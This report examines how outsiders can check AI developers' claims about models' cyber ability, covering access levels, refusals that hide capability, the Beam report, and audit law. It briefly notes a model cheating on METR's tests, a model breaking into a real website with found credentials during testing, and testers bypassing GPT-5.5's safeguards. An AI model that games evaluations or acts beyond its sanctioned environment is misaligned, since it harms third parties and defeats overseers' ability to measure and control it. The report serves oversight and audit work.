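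Since September, Sonnet 5.5 has passed higher-risk cyber requests to Sonnet 5, a weaker model, so the earlier claim that Sonnet 5 has limited cyber capability now also supports the case that Sonnet 5.5 is safe. If Sonnet 5's low scores partly reflect refusals or too little effort from the testers, passing requests to it is less of a safeguard than it seems.

### Comparable claims in later releases

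Anthropic's releases in September moved away from claims of weak cyber capability. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released until then. It found that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on its cyber tests, and that Sonnet 5.5 was comparable to Opus 5. On its Transparency Hub, which summarises its models, Anthropic (2026) presents Sonnet 5.5 as a faster and cheaper complement to Opus 5.5 that is best at well-defined everyday tasks. It presented Sonnet 5 in a similar way, but Sonnet 5.5 has cyber skills that call for stronger safeguards.

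OpenAI has generally made claims about its safeguards rather than about reduced capability. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) emphasises the strength of the model's safeguards and OpenAI's red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. By September, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of cyber risk. Low capability scores would neither support nor undermine claims about how well safeguards work. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a method that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

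A developer can also make a model look better or worse by choosing what to compare it with. SoftwareReviews points out that OpenAI's CyberGym chart showed its two models well ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 but left out Mythos, which scored slightly higher than either, at 83%. Anthropic, by contrast, compared Sonnet 5 with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, which makes Sonnet 5 look weak. Both sets of scores are accurate, but each comparison favours the developer's message.

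Google's safety framework leads to another kind of claim, about whether a model has reached a critical capability level. To check such a claim, an outsider would need to know which tests Google used, what score would have counted as reaching the level, and how hard the testers tried to get the model to reach it. Knowing that one Gemini model scores below another would not show whether either had reached the level.

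## Who can check a developer's claim, and with what access

Anyone can compare the scores in two system cards, but finding out why a score is low usually takes access that only the developer can give. An outsider can see from the published figures that Sonnet 5 did worse on CyberGym than Sonnet 4.6, but not whether it refused the tasks or was unable to do them.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort outside access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the replies, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. A developer can extend this by switching off its classifiers or supplying a helpful-only version of the model. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability of each possible next token, and lets testers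 train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives testers the model's full internal activity and the classifiers.

### What each level of access can show

A developer may play down a model's cyber risk by claiming that it did not train the model on cyber tasks, that it reduced the model's cyber ability, or that it blocks misuse, and each claim needs different evidence.

| What the tester has | No cyber training | Ability reduced | Misuse blocked |
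|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Can reveal a contradiction | Can reveal a contradiction | Can reveal a reported failure |
| The product as sold | Almost no evidence | A high score counts against a large reduction | One success refutes the claim for that task |
| The model with safeguards off | Weak evidence | A high score counts against a large reduction | Shows how much ability the safeguards must contain |
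| A helpful-only version | Weak evidence | Shows whether refusals caused a low score | Shows what an attacker gets if refusals fail too |
| Weights the tester can train further | Weak evidence | Shows how easily the ability returns | No direct evidence |
| Training records | Can confirm or refute the claim | Can confirm it if an untreated version exists | No direct evidence |

Anyone can read published documents, and doing so can reveal mistakes, such as the wrong OSS-Fuzz figure in Anthropic's card for Opus 5. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

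An outsider can also run a public benchmark such as ExploitBench on the product that customers use. This measures the model, its refusals and the classifiers together, so a score of zero is weak evidence that the model lacks skill. Charnock and colleagues add that request limits may allow too few runs for a clear result. The developer may also mistake testers who send hundreds of exploit requests for attackers. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith research that follows established practices.

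Testers can check a comparison such as "much lower ability" when the safeguards are off. UK AISI and CAISI tested American models this way in July, and noted that the public versions have the safeguards on. The results still include any refusals that come from the model itself.

Testing a helpful-only version shows whether a low score comes from refusals or from a lack of skill. The released Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of the CyberGym flaws. If a helpful-only version reproduced 70%, refusals would explain the released model's lower score, and anyone who got past them could still use the skill. If the helpful-only version also scored about 53%, the weakness would be real. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access, because the developer hands over no weights and reveals nothing about the model's internal workings.

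Testers who can train the model further can measure how much ability an attacker could restore. Such testing is most useful for open-weight models, and for closed models that customers can adapt through the developer's service. The closest published result comes from biology. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that removing dangerous data from the training of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the effect would not necessarily survive further training. Cyber skill may behave differently, since a model can learn much of it from ordinary code.

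A tester who can see token probabilities can detect a small chance of success that a few hundred trials can miss, by checking what probability the model gave to the correct answer. This works best for short answers. An exploit takes hundreds of steps and can follow many routes, so no single probability gives the chance of completing it.

Training records are the only direct evidence for a claim about training. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, a developer lists the topics and sources it excluded. At the next, it states what share of the material has both harmless and harmful uses and estimates how much got past its filters. At the highest, it explains the whole selection process and lets evaluators search the data under controlled conditions.

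Data alone would not settle Anthropic's claim that it "did not deliberately train" Sonnet 5 on cyber tasks, because "deliberately" refers to intention. An auditor would also need plans, staff interviews and records of how the company used its computers. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to all three. Records of computer use could show, for example, whether a developer had spent weeks on reinforcement learning with exploit tasks.

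### Who does the checking

AISI and CAISI are taxpayer-funded government bodies. They choose their own tests, keep many of the tasks private and publish their own findings, although some of AISI's results for Opus 5 appeared in Anthropic's system card. Their main weakness is that they need the developer's consent to test an unreleased closed model or to have its safeguards switched off. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Consent matters less once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the institutes can then run the model themselves.

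Irregular works more closely with developers. OpenAI (2026) calls it an external testing partner, and other developers use its private tasks. Irregular sometimes runs the test itself, but Anthropic, for instance, runs nine of Irregular's CyScenarioBench challenges on its own. Using outside tasks prevents a developer from writing an easy test, but the developer still controls the harness, the number of attempts and what it reports. Irregular has published its own assessment of GPT-6 Astra, but readers often have only the developer's summary.

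METR, a non-profit, chooses its own methods and publishes its own conclusions, including its account of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. But it depends on developers for early access and private information. In one evaluation, according to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could report this but couldn't check it from OpenAI's statement alone.

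Epoch AI needs no permission for work based on public evidence, such as its review of Mythos Preview. Academics who build benchmarks can also choose their own tests and publish the results for any model on sale. They need the developer's help only for restricted models. Lee and Brumley needed it to include Mythos Preview in ExploitBench. Brundage and colleagues report that two competing developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also assessed the safety of each other's systems.

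Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators have the same access as ordinary customers. When a developer grants more, it usually does so under a confidential contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. Some system cards don't name the evaluators. If a card contains no outside cyber result, a reader can't tell whether no outsider ran a test or the developer left the result out.

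Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill also have a reason to be gentle with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in seeing more of this work. Their criticism of the current terms is still persuasive because they know the arrangements at first hand.

Outside evaluators are also limited by time, and had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 before release. Charnock and colleagues think one to three weeks is often only enough to find obvious problems, because testers don't have time to build a suitable harness or repeat a test that went wrong. A low score from a short test is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

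### The Beam technical report

In November 2026, the company Reflection published the weights of Beam, a model built for coding and agentic work. Reflection (2026) writes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* that it selected the training data to exclude operational offensive cyber content, such as exploit collections, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods. It also trained Beam to refuse harmful cyber requests.

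This claim is stronger than Anthropic's about Sonnet 5, which could be true even if Anthropic had left every exploit on the public web in the training data.

The extent of the exclusion is unclear. Reflection says it filtered duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content out of the 23.8 trillion tokens used in pretraining, Beam's first and largest training stage, and that future filtering will look for individual harms. This suggests that Beam's pretraining had no filter specifically for cyber content. Reflection may have excluded the material by choosing its sources carefully, or it may have excluded it only from the later stages.

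Reflection measured Beam's offensive ability with 50 capture-the-flag challenges supplied by Irregular. Forty test single skills and ten come from CyScenarioBench. Beam worked alone in an isolated environment and could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge. A challenge counted as solved only if Beam produced the exact hidden text.

| Difficulty | Challenges | Beam's result | Other open models |
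|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 9 solved | Most solved all or nearly all |
| Medium | 21 | About half solved | About half to two-thirds solved |
| Hard | 14 | Second-highest number solved | Between 1 and 6 solved |
| Expert | 1 | Not solved | Solved by one model |

The test shows that Beam has working offensive skills, roughly in line with comparable open models, but not whether Reflection excluded the data. Beam could have learned to solve these challenges from ordinary programming and general writing about security, even if the exclusion was complete, or from exploits that Reflection failed to remove. Irregular keeps its challenges private, so Beam probably did not remember the solutions, but that doesn't establish what else was in the training data.

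A score of zero would not have confirmed the exclusion either, because refusals or a poor harness can produce one. These may also have lowered Beam's scores. A model that lacked offensive knowledge would normally fall behind on the hard challenges first, but Beam did comparatively badly on the easy ones and well on the hard ones. With so few challenges, this could be due to chance. It could also be due to refusals, but Reflection gives no refusal count for this test and mentions no helpful-only version. It acknowledges that its harness was not tuned for security work and that a better one could raise the scores.

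Irregular also evaluated Beam with its own private challenges. Beam's average success rates ranged from 43% to 60% across the categories of single tasks, and it completed no CyScenarioBench scenario. Irregular concluded that the tested model could give skilled attackers limited help with narrow tasks and did not materially change the threat. This evaluation supports Reflection's low risk rating better than the 50 challenges do, because Reflection did not run it, although the published account is Reflection's summary. It is no better than the 50 challenges as evidence about the training data.

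Reflection could measure the effect of the exclusion by training a second version on the unfiltered data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the filtered version had a lower cyber score, that would show that the filtering worked to some extent, but not that it was complete.

Checking completeness requires the data itself, and a random sample would not be enough. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 documents chosen at random from the pretraining data and finds no exploits. By the rule used earlier for failed trials, the true share could still be as high as

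3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

If the documents are of similar length, 0.03% of them would contain about 7 billion of the 23.8 trillion tokens, which could include a very large library of exploits. An auditor would do better to search the data for well-known exploit collections and malware, and to check the list of sources and the records of what the filters removed. Beam's published weights let anyone test the model or train it further, but they don't contain a readable copy of the training data.

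### The tested version and the released version

An outside evaluator's results describe the version of the model it received. AISI often tests before release, so it may get an early checkpoint, as it did with Opus 5. Its results can then understate the released model's capability.

Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during four weeks of testing that the results no longer describe the released version. If evaluators wait for the final version, the developer has to either delay the release or release the model before testing is finished.

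Safeguards change even more easily than models, since a developer can update a classifier without retraining anything. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI's testers had got past them, but, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from checking the result. The published evidence shows that an earlier version of the safeguards failed, and includes no result from AISI for the final one. The fix may have worked well, but customers had to rely on OpenAI's word that it did.

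A repeat test after release would catch many of these differences. At AISI's average cost per run, five attempts at each of its 70 comparison tasks would cost about $3,500, plus staff time. But the evaluator would need continued access to the model with its safeguards off, because the ordinary product would block many of the tasks. Charnock and colleagues also recommend keeping the tested version available after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat the original test.

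Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding lapse when the model, the software around it or another important assumption changes. Under that rule, AISI's first safeguard result for GPT-5.5 would have expired as soon as OpenAI changed the classifiers, but the rule would not have provided a new result.

### What the law requires

SB 53, California's September 2025 law on the most capable models, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, according to the law firm ZwillGen, which adds that a system card can serve as the report. The law does not require companies to use outside evaluators, so a developer can comply by stating that nobody outside the company tested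 the model. Another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), describes the duty as disclosing the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)".

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the audit industry time to grow, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. Legislators dropped the requirement before the bill became law. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar clause after months of negotiations under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that amendments in December 2025 brought the New York law closer to California's.

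Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, in a law signed in July 2026. The law's revenue threshold is $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits are annual and begin in January 2028 at the earliest. Developers must give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The state can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold, and up to $3 million for later ones.

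The Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework and does not have to test a model. Under such an audit, Anthropic might have to show how it placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers. The auditor would not have to check whether Sonnet 5 has "much lower ability" than Opus 4.8, or whether the tiers are sensible. A vague framework may also make the audit easier to pass.

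In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that only registered auditors will be allowed to offer or carry out AI audits. Neither summary mentions a duty for developers to hire an auditor. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study how to license auditors.

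The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which applies to the companies that sign it, comes closest to requiring outside tests of the models themselves. *AI Audits*, a research memo that compares the code with American bills, lists independent outside evaluations as part of the report a developer prepares on each model. Charnock and colleagues write that signatories must give evaluators "appropriate" access, and that the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is about four times as long as evaluators had with Sonnet 4.5.

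The code does not specify what access is "appropriate". It could mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to their own three access levels, which range from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, but this is their proposal, not an official reading. A signatory could argue that a week of black-box results plus three weeks of further questions is enough, while an evaluator might expect a helpful-only model and details of the training data.

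No British law requires developers to let AISI test their models. The US federal government has actively opposed state regulation of the most capable models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that one federal proposal, the GAAIA, would require independent third-party assessment. The Center also expects many developers to follow the strictest common state standard everywhere, which would extend the effect of the Illinois audits well beyond Illinois.

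### Proposals for independent audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples of this level. At the second level, which they propose as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth and highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet.

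The first two levels differ greatly for a claim like Anthropic's about Sonnet 5. A first-level auditor could confirm that the scores in the card match the test records. A second-level auditor might also look at the training data and ask how Anthropic chose its four cyber tests.

Policy groups disagree about whether governments should require such audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues against relying on disclosure, quoting California's own expert report that "Transparency alone is insufficient". A Carnegie Endowment study, *Trust but Verify* (2026), takes a middle position, calling SB 53 a critical first step that produces evidence for later rules and saying that California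 needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

Cost is a common objection. Running the tests is cheap for a large developer, but staff have to negotiate terms, prepare secure access and answer questions. Delay may be a bigger problem. Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, longer than the 24 days between Anthropic's releases of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person to save time. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits will always cost something, and that a careful company could lose ground if its competitors avoid them. That is a reason to apply the duty to every large developer, as Illinois does.

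If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor that finds too many problems may lose the client. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in scandals their auditors had failed to prevent. They propose disclosure of financial ties, limits on shopping for a favourable auditor, and a non-profit body that supervises auditors under government-approved standards and can withdraw their accreditation. They also want a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, which is difficult in such a small field. Since working on the Carnegie study, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to a California state agency.

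Developers also have legitimate secrets. Researchers have shown that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and training data is among a company's most valuable assets. An evaluator that works for several developers might accidentally carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle comparable secrets with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and on-site inspections, and that testers can use many grey-box methods while the weights stay on the developer's computers. These measures protect the developer well, but the public then sees only a shortened report and has to trust the auditor, so the auditor's independence matters more.

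The security objection became much stronger in the summer of 2026. In a test that Irregular ran on OpenAI models, the target's invented name happened to match a real internet domain. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and a model broke into the real website and used credentials it found there. An incident in an AISI test began on 25 July, and AISI's monitoring detected it three days later. Both tests used models with reduced safeguards, the kind of access evaluators need to measure ability.

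OpenAI responded by reviewing how it agrees on the scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping conditions for outside tests, but did not call for an end to them. Keeping the tests inside the company would not remove the danger, since the more serious break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own testing. Giving outsiders a helpful-only model does add a risk of theft or misuse, so it makes sense to limit that access to evaluators with strong security. This may exclude many academics and small non-profits, and leave the deepest checks to a few government bodies and contractors.

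Even a secure and independent auditor may be too slow. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose automatic monitoring between full audits, with a new review after a major release or a serious incident. Automatic monitoring could work for tests that a computer can grade, but it would be harder for training records, where someone has to judge whether a developer's account of its data is complete.

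Some California legislators want to place auditors permanently inside major AI companies. Their proposed Assure Act would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Auditors inside a company could follow a model from training to release, and would be better placed to notice if the version on sale differed from the one outsiders had tested.
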